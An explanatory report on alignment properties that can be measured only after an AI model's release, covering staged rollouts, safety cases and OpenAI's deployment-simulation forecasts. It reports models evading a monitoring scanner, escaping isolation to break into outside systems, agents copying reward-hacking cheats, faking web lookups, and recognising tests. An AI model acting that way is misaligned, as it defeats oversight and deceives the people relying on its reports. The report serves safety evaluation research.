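# Alignment measurements that can be made only after release, and their place in staged rollouts and safety cases

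## How AI models are released and how their safety is argued

A company about to open a new chatbot to a hundred million people has to judge whether the chatbot is safe enough before any of them have used it, but some of the evidence will come only from their use. Large developers run many pre-release evaluations, which are tests done before people outside the developer's own testing begin to use the model. But testers have to guess what users will ask, and some behaviour is so rare, or builds up so slowly over weeks of use by one person, that no test of a practical size will catch it. A post-release-only measurement is one that no pre-release test can replace at the precision the decision needs. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, wrote that developers may be unable to detect a system's effects before deployment, yet cannot wait for long-term evidence when systems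 are powerful and high-risk.

Developers have mostly responded by releasing models in stages. More recently, some have also tried to write a proper argument before each stage for why it is safe to continue.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most of the evidence that arrives late concerns alignment properties (how a model tends to behave) rather than capabilities (what it is able to do). OpenAI's September 2026 statement *Path to Astra* describes a capability. With the right tools and access, the model Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. Whether Astra would break into a system when a user had only asked it to tidy up a database is a question about alignment.

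Alignment properties include honesty, avoiding sycophancy, and staying within the task. An honest model reports truthfully on its own work, such as whether it ran the tests the user asked for. Sycophancy is researchers' term for flattery, such as praising a weak business plan or giving way to a user who is wrong. Staying within the task matters more as models work for hours with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that got around a scanner meant to check its actions. It did so through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, and it wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it intended to get around the scanner.

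One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a tendency is a rate, which depends on the users and tasks over which it is measured. The same model might flatter one user in fifty on a site for programmers and one in five on a site for aspiring novelists, so a flattery rate is hard to interpret without knowing which users it covers. A developer who wants to know the rate among next month's users has to estimate it from other evidence until those users' conversations take place.

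Company policy developed around capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 policy on severe harms, OpenAI evaluates its models' capabilities before deployment to see whether they reach predefined thresholds. This kind of test works fairly well for capabilities, though testers can fail to elicit everything a model can do. It works less well for tendencies, because how often a model shows them depends on a population that doesn't exist before release.

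### The path from training to general use

A model is released when people outside the developer's own testing begin to use it, and this can happen in stages. The usual path has six steps, though few models go through all of them.

| Step | Who uses the model | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research | Researchers, on isolated machines | Yes, by stopping the work |
| Staff use | Employees, for their ordinary jobs | Yes |
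| Selected partners | Outside organisations that the developer has vetted | Yes, if the model runs on the developer's servers |
| A small share of users | A few per cent of the public, say | Yes, by sending them back to the old version |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Yes, at a rising cost to people who have come to rely on it |
| Public weights | Anyone who downloads the file | No |

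The weights in the last row are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Solaiman also distinguishes hosted models from downloadable ones, noting that a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts, whereas downloaded models are hard to track and users can more easily disable their content filters. Weights that a developer plans to keep private can still leak. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

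OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, staff use and outside release. The fullest summary is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. At outside release, the number and variety of users and tasks jump, and some users try to make the model do harm. OpenAI then adds investigation after the fact, in which AI agents and human reviewers look for patterns across many accounts. It also limits some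 stronger capabilities to vetted experts, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences.

As a model is used more widely, OpenAI depends more on the model's own tendencies, which are what it finds hardest to measure before release. This is uncomfortable, but it is hard to see an alternative for a general-purpose assistant, since a model kept isolated is of little use to the public.

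The "yes" entries in the table need some care, because withdrawing access to a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI showed that staff use is reversible in July 2026, when it paused its employees' use of the model that had evaded the scanner and rebuilt the safety system around it. But that same month, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened at the stage in the table's first row, where stopping should be easiest. In September, another research model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output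 within 35 seconds of an order to halt, 日本時事新聞 reports.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

People usually cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as the precedent for staged release. OpenAI built it in four sizes and at first released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough gauge of its power). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

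Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave the company's reasons for delaying the larger models. They worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The delay left time to analyse the risks and benefits of each size, and to use what they learned from the small models when deciding about the large ones. They also hoped it would give researchers and the public time to adapt. Meanwhile, they watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions access to investigate particular questions. Cornell University, for instance, studied how susceptible people are to disinformation from language models.

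The forums contained some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no evidence that it had happened. Solaiman and colleagues list this finding among the reasons for publishing the two largest versions, so GPT-2 is an early case of field evidence from one release stage informing the decision on the next. They also note that monitoring public forums reveals little about states or organised criminals, who do not discuss their plans there.

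In hindsight, the GPT-2 release had two further weaknesses. First, the model available to the public that summer was smaller than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release, and a lack of misuse of a weak model is limited evidence about a stronger one. Staged access today more often keeps the model the same and widens the group of users, which avoids this problem. Second, every GPT-2 stage made weights public, so OpenAI could have stopped at any size but could not have withdrawn a larger model once it was out. By the end, even stopping would have achieved little, because students elsewhere had replicated the model, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI published.

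### Safety cases

Staging settles the order in which people get a model. It leaves open what a developer ought to be able to show before each step, and the most developed answer to that is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define one as an organised chain of reasoning, backed by evidence, for the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A safety case has four parts. The objective is the safety requirement that the system has to meet. The argument is the chain of claims leading to the conclusion that it meets it, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope fixes the conditions under which the whole thing holds. An invented example fits on three lines:

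- **Objective and scope:** Over the next three months, when adults use the assistant for office work in the company's own app, it misreports what it has done in fewer than 1 task in 10,000.
- **Argument:** The assistant misreported less often than that in testing, and the test tasks resembled the ones that these users will bring.
- **Evidence:** Graders (people or models that label outputs) checked 50,000 test tasks and found no misreport.

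Zero cases in 50,000 tasks is decent evidence. If the graders miss nothing, it rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a true rate above about 1 in 17,000 on tasks of the same kind. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the test tasks resembled the users' tasks. Nobody can check that until there are users, so evidence from after release would enter the safety case here.

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This approach comes from older industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, showing that something was safe had traditionally meant showing that it followed the design rules. A series of accidents between the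 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following rules led companies to think hard enough about their own systems. Safety cases later spread to other industries, including aerospace, defence and self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and critics say they can create false assurance.

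The easiest safety argument to make for AI has been that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch such a case for a model open to anyone with a free account. The model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. No one can observe so low a rate directly, so the sketch relies on capability tests, outside testers who attack the model, and forecasts of how much later improvements might add. Once the model has improved by more than the case allows for, the developer has to write a new one.

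Developers can rely on that argument less and less. A developer whose model has reached a level like Astra's in cybersecurity can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue instead either that the safeguards around the model are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. The second argument is a claim about an alignment property, and such properties are hard to measure.

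Feakins and colleagues object that most of this literature treats a safety case as something to write at the moment of deployment. In the industries that invented safety cases, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they take the system out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. They are surely right that a document written once, for launch day, cannot include what the developer learns afterwards. The aircraft comparison seems weaker, because aerospace engineers can usually explain why a design choice makes a part less likely to fail, while developers of language models can rarely explain why one makes a model more honest or less prone to flattery. For now, safety cases for language models have to rely more on tests and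 records of use than those in aviation do.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

Nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute in early 2025. Their list of open problems includes how to word the top-level claim and how far evaluation results generalise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, similarly calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that the company is building towards. OpenAI doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It does want structured safety documentation to be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training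 by trial and reward) continues, so the documentation would be written well before release.

In the meantime, OpenAI requires both a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to the public, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The reviews appear to affect releases, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra among other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Still, a review is only a procedure for deciding. A safety case would be the argument under review, and it would let an outsider see which claim had failed when a model was held back, or which claim had justified going ahead when it was not.

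Safety assessments already draw on evidence from use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to learning from "iterative deployment" as well as from theory, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. Before a public release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised while employees were using the model. Unlike most test results, these alerts come from real work. But an AI company's employees, many of whom write code, are not representative of users such as lonely teenagers or shopkeepers doing their accounts. An absence of alerts from staff use therefore leaves it uncertain how often the same model will flatter the public.

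## Which alignment properties can be observed only after release

Whether a developer has to wait until after release to measure how often a model flatters the public depends on how precisely it needs to know the rate. A developer that would release the model at one flattering reply in fifty and hold it back at one in five can probably decide from a rough test on old conversations. But if it has promised that the new model will flatter no more often than the old one, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point may matter, and the rough test won't be precise enough to detect it.

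Anyone who claims that a property can be observed only after release should be able to name the behaviour, the users and tasks, the period, and the margin of error that the decision can tolerate. The measurement can be made only after release if no test the developer could reasonably run beforehand would come within that margin.

### Impossible, impractical and skipped tests

Developers discover some properties of a model only after release, for three different reasons. Sometimes the thing to measure did not exist earlier. If a model keeps learning from its users, no one can test before release the model it will become after months of use. More often, a test was possible but would have been too imprecise or too expensive. No one expects a developer to hire a million people to use a model for a year before launch. And sometimes the developer simply did not test for the property. OpenAI's release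 checks did not include a test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

A measurement is post-release-only if it is impossible or impractical to make before release. A developer that skips a feasible test has the same gap in its knowledge at launch, but it can close that gap by running the test.

Whether a measurement was impractical before release or merely skipped is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change as testing gets easier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to forecast an unreleased model's behaviour by having it respond to past users' conversations. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of about 3 in 100,000. For ordinary chat, a developer with a large archive of conversations can therefore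 no longer claim that a rate of 1 in 10,000 is impossible to measure, even roughly, before release.

There is also a proof that random testing can fail however carefully the tester analyses the results. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs, called triggers. They make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of the inputs after release. $L$ is the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. On every other input, a safe model and an unsafe one give identical outputs. A tester who draws $m$ inputs at random misses every trigger with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and then has no way to tell the two models apart. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk after release, there is a case in which the average error is at least

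$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but a tenth of real use, and each does the maximum harm. A tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no triggers. The true risk is either zero or 10 per cent, and the tester's estimate will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one trigger.

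If testers can choose their inputs freely, the guaranteed error shrinks to at most $\varepsilon L/4$, which is tiny here, unless someone has hidden the trigger by cryptographic means. One of Srivastava's own examples is a self-driving car that its makers test mostly on clear roads and that someone then drives in a snowy region, but the makers could have tested it in snow before release. The theorem therefore supports the label for triggers that nobody thought of, but not for foreseeable conditions that the makers failed to test.

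### Rare behaviour and unforeseen uses

By the same arithmetic as in the 50,000-task safety case, ruling out a misbehaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take about 30 million graded test conversations with no cases. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten cases daily. A trial on 1 per cent of its traffic would collect 30 million conversations in a month.

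Release provides more conversations to check but doesn't make the grader more accurate. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, those ten real cases will be mixed in with a thousand false alarms each day. Rare behaviour is much easier to find after release if it has visible effects outside the conversation, such as a deleted database and a customer complaint, than if only a grader could notice it.

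A developer can't write a test for a use it hasn't imagined. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to keep evaluating models after deployment, when users may find new applications or new ways of prompting. Its example of how long this can take is a capability of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when they prompted it to write out its reasoning step by step. There is no obvious reason to expect bad tendencies to be discovered any faster.

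Release exposes a model to a very large number of people with their own purposes. A developer can get some of this exposure earlier by letting outside partners use the model however they like, so the properties observable only after release are those that a few hundred inventive outsiders would miss. Even after release, someone has to look for things that nobody has listed in advance. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count tracking unforeseen outputs among the main purposes of monitoring. But one participant in their workshops said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

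### Users and models that adapt to each other

Over weeks of use, a chatbot with a memory collects facts about its user, and the user learns what to expect from the chatbot. Researchers can study how the collected facts affect the model without releasing it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gathered two weeks of real interaction from 38 people and gave it to models as context. The models tended to agree with the user more with this context than without it, and the largest increases came with memory profiles, the summaries of a user that some systems keep. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a benchmark for flattery across sessions, tests three popular memory systems on it, and finds that such systems may increase flattery. A developer that ships a memory feature without this kind of test has left out a check it could have run before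 release.

The user's side of a conversation is harder to reproduce before release, because a person in an old transcript cannot react to a new model. A user who gets warmer answers may confide more, check the answers less, or come back every evening. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such changes because it regenerates only a single reply, although simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as under-researched.

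In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a rate that testing before release could still detect. But some people had Claude script their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and few testers would think to continue for that long. Some users also came back to say that they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, a consequence that simulated users cannot experience.

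Moderate or severe cases became more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot determine why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have been leaving feedback. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so a developer who tracked only thumbs-up ratings after release would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

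### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Effects that build up slowly seem like natural candidates for properties that can be observed only after release, and persuasion is the best-studied example. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people and found AI reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. But these conversations were set up for the study, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

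In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups to test persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. The first group got a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second got the same chatbot unmodified, and the third got the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-way policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

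Part of this tenfold gap may arise because persuasive effects fade over time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40 per cent of its initial size, it would still be about four times the covert one. The rest of the gap presumably arises because people discuss economic policy with a chatbot only seldom and briefly.

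A large effect from slow persuasion can be detected before release. An eight-week study with 3,160 participants was enough to make one look very unlikely on this topic, and any big developer could afford such a study before a launch. A small effect is much harder to detect. If the study's groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and a plain comparison of two such groups has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of 0.034. Adjusting for people's earlier views would help, but without that, a reliable test for an effect of this size would need roughly 27,000 people in two groups for each topic. A one-point shift in opinion across 100 million users may well be worth knowing about, and for an effect that small, the claim that a pre-release test is impractical starts to look reasonable.

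A real release would add those numbers, more time, and people who repeat to their friends what the chatbot told them. It would also show persuasion that nobody asked for, whereas the experimenters had built their chatbot to argue. But unless the developer arranged for them, it would lack the comparison group and the questions about people's views that made the experiment informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence in real-world use of the strong persuasion that studies report. There may be little of it, or nobody may have been able to detect effects of one point.

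### Cheating among many agents

Groups of interacting agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can be studied without a release, although few tests involve hundreds of copies at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The experiments covered six commercial models, but most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible, so an agent whose code passed the faulty test had cheated.

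Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

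Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it was 12 per cent at the end.

A developer that tests its models one at a time would miss agents copying one another's cheats, and Vaid recommends evaluations in which agents see one another's graded work. The models were already on sale at the time, but none of the experiments required customers. This copying can therefore be observed before release, at least in teams like those tested.

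The rate at which agents start cheating in real workplaces is more likely to be observable only after release. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a bad test. The results also depended heavily on wording. Single agents that read one extra sentence, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents with an empty team record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Customers write their own instructions, and a developer can't know before release how many will include a similar sentence.

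### Misalignment that spreads during use

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more dangerous kind of contagion. One copy of a model that started out with largely benign aims might adopt an ambitious and harmful one, for instance when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task. It could pass the aim to other copies through shared code or memory files, or eventually by tampering with the servers that run the model. A copy with a long-term goal would have a motive to spread it, so that more copies would work towards it. Redwood cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X as a real case of an unintended trait spreading in use.

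Redwood Research argues that this takes less skill than deceiving testers, since there may be nothing to find at the time of testing. It thinks the scenario is quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it criticizes companies' planning for the next models. Of the five companies whose reports it discusses, only Anthropic addressed the danger explicitly, in its risk report on Claude Mythos.

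Vaid's results support one step in this argument, because ordinary models copied misbehaviour through a shared record. They give less support to the idea that the misbehaviour lasts. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those who had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. However, an agent that games a test gains nothing by recruiting others, so these results are weak evidence about an aim that would benefit from spreading.

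A developer can test how misalignment spreads by planting a misaligned copy, much as Vaid planted a cheater, but it cannot easily produce the rare first case on demand. That case requires real tasks with real resources, which employees give the model before any customer does, and Redwood is mainly concerned with models that companies use internally. Staff use might well reveal the early signs, if anyone is monitoring for them.

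### Models that learn from their users

Much of the testing described so far relies on users getting the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what happens if a model's weights change continuously in use. Its hypothetical example, CodeBot, refuses to write malware and passes its safety tests. After launch, it learns from every suggestion that users accept or reject. Users who push back against a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually refuses less, without anyone attacking it. After six months, the test results no longer describe the model in use.

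A memory feature only adds text for the model to read, and a developer can delete that text, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the model's weights.

A model that keeps learning from its users after release is the strongest example of something that can't be fully tested beforehand, because its later weights depend on conversations that have not happened. A developer could still let a copy learn from last year's conversations and check whether it becomes less likely to refuse requests it should refuse. That would show whether drift is likely, but not how next year's users will change the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating it again when it exceeds those limits. In January 2026, it also wrote that frontier models were not yet using continual learning at scale. As long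 as weights stay fixed between updates, a developer can test each update before releasing it, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended for any update that could increase risk.

### Models that recognise tests

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a model that understands its situation could deliberately behave well during evaluation. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger would be the model's belief that the situation is real. If that belief never arises in tests and always arises in use, then $\varepsilon$ is 0, $\delta$ is 1, and the error is at least $L/4$ no matter how many tests the developer runs.

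Developers can narrow this gap by building tests from real conversations, which contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. The gap is widest when high stakes are the clue. A developer can't responsibly give a model control of a customer's bank account to see whether it would steal, and the model may recognise a fake account. Release adds real situations, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model may also know that the developer monitors its live conversations and adjust its behaviour. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour of this kind as a barrier to monitoring deployed systems.

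### Whether the label excuses poor testing

Developers have an incentive to claim that a property can be observed only after release, because they pay for the tests they run, while early users bear much of the harm from skipped tests. A developer should therefore justify the claim separately for each property, at a stated precision. It might be able to justify the claim for a one-point drift in opinion but not for a ten-point drift measured with the same survey. The developer should publish the best test it could have run before release, what that test would have cost, and how far it would have fallen short of what the release decision required.

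Developers would be making these estimates about themselves, which is a weakness, and outsiders can correct it only where they can try the test. This is sometimes possible. Vaid, a sole academic author, paid for access to companies' models. The label also doesn't entitle a developer to release a model. If the harm would be severe and the evidence could come only from the people who would be harmed, that may be a good reason not to release it.

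The table uses the release stages described earlier. Research and staff use come before release, so properties that appear during them can be observed before the public has access.

| Property | Why tests fall short | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copying a teammate's cheat | They don't, if the test agents share a record | Research |
| Spread of a harmful aim between copies | The first case is rare and needs real tasks | Staff use |
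| Conduct when the stakes are real | The model may recognise a test | Staff use |
| How often customers' agents start cheating | Customers write their own instructions | Selected partners |
| Misbehaviour in a use nobody foresaw | Nobody can write the test | Selected partners, often general release |
| Misbehaviour in 1 conversation in 10 million | Rarity | A small share of users, after about a month |
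| Flattery as user and model adapt | Recorded users can't react | A small share of users, after some weeks |
| A one-point shift in opinion | Needs tens of thousands of people for weeks | A small share of users, with a comparison group |
| Drift in a model that learns in use | The later weights don't exist yet | A small share of users |

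## How far release can be simulated in advance

A developer can try to measure a new model's behaviour before release by replaying old conversations through it, a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call deployment simulation. For ordinary chat, this provides much of the information that was once available only after release, including a rough rate for each known kind of misbehaviour. But a few of OpenAI's forecasts were badly wrong, and the company could not tell which ones until after release.

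### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, with settings and tools as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
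4. The developer adds anything important to its list, freezes the instructions for its graders, and has them label the replies. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same frozen graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, also use real messages, but only ones that led earlier models to misbehave. A model that fails 5 per cent of them might misbehave once in a thousand ordinary replies or once in a million, depending on how often such messages occur. The failure rate on a random sample of messages is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

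Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with four successive models in the GPT-5 series, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before replying. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, coding work, other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. Graders did not look for flattery, though the same method could forecast it if OpenAI added a grader for it.

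### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

The simplest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent).

That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were about extremist content, where every model had passed every prompt, so the tests forecast no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation's correct calls on extremism also rested on very small differences. Before GPT-5.1, for example, its estimate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of about one reply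 in 200,000.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew last year's rates could have ranked them fairly well.

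The real competitor is therefore the assumption that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4, and the data did not support them. They gave each forecast $p$ a score based on the observed rate $q$:

$$S = -\left[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

A lower score is better, and the penalty is steep for calling something very rare that then happens often. The simulation scored better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Some of the forecasts behind that result, per 100,000 replies:

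| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

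The average depends heavily on a few rows. The success on lying about tools almost exactly offsets the failure on fabricated facts (the fourth row), and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation's prediction was closer than a prediction of "no change" in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The 8 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because "no change" is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and a developer can't know beforehand which cases they will be. Still, "no change" can never predict an increase, while the simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before launch.

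### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browsing tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had looked something up on the web. This small deception first appeared in GPT-5.1 and made up most of that model's deceptive behaviour in use. In *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) traced calculator hacking to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

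Probably no one would have written a test for this behaviour in advance. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of a simulated release would have caught it anyway, because such an audit involves checking the new model's replies for anything odd. The behaviour did not need to appear already in the old conversations, which came from GPT-5. It was also common enough that a random sample would have contained many examples.

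However, the researchers ran this audit with hindsight, and finding one common behaviour is weak evidence that it would find others. The detection limit they registered for new kinds of misbehaviour, about 3 in 100,000, depends on the strong assumption that the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which is reassuring only as far as that assumption holds.

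By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list, and the simulation only had to estimate its rate. It forecast that the rate would fall by 85 per cent, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

### An unfaithful environment and changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate of a misbehaviour when the new model $X$ replies to conversations from the old model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate in real use of $X$. Then

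$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The middle quantity, $r(X \to X)$, comes from replaying the new model's real conversations with that same model. In a perfect environment it would equal $r(X)$, apart from chance, so the last fraction measures how unfaithful the environment is. The fraction before it measures the effect of changed traffic. The two errors can partly cancel. If changed traffic makes a forecast too high by a factor of 2 and the environment makes it too low by a factor of 3, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

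For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a difference they have since corrected. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the error from changed traffic, since rates often drifted more while one model was in use than they changed between neighbouring models.

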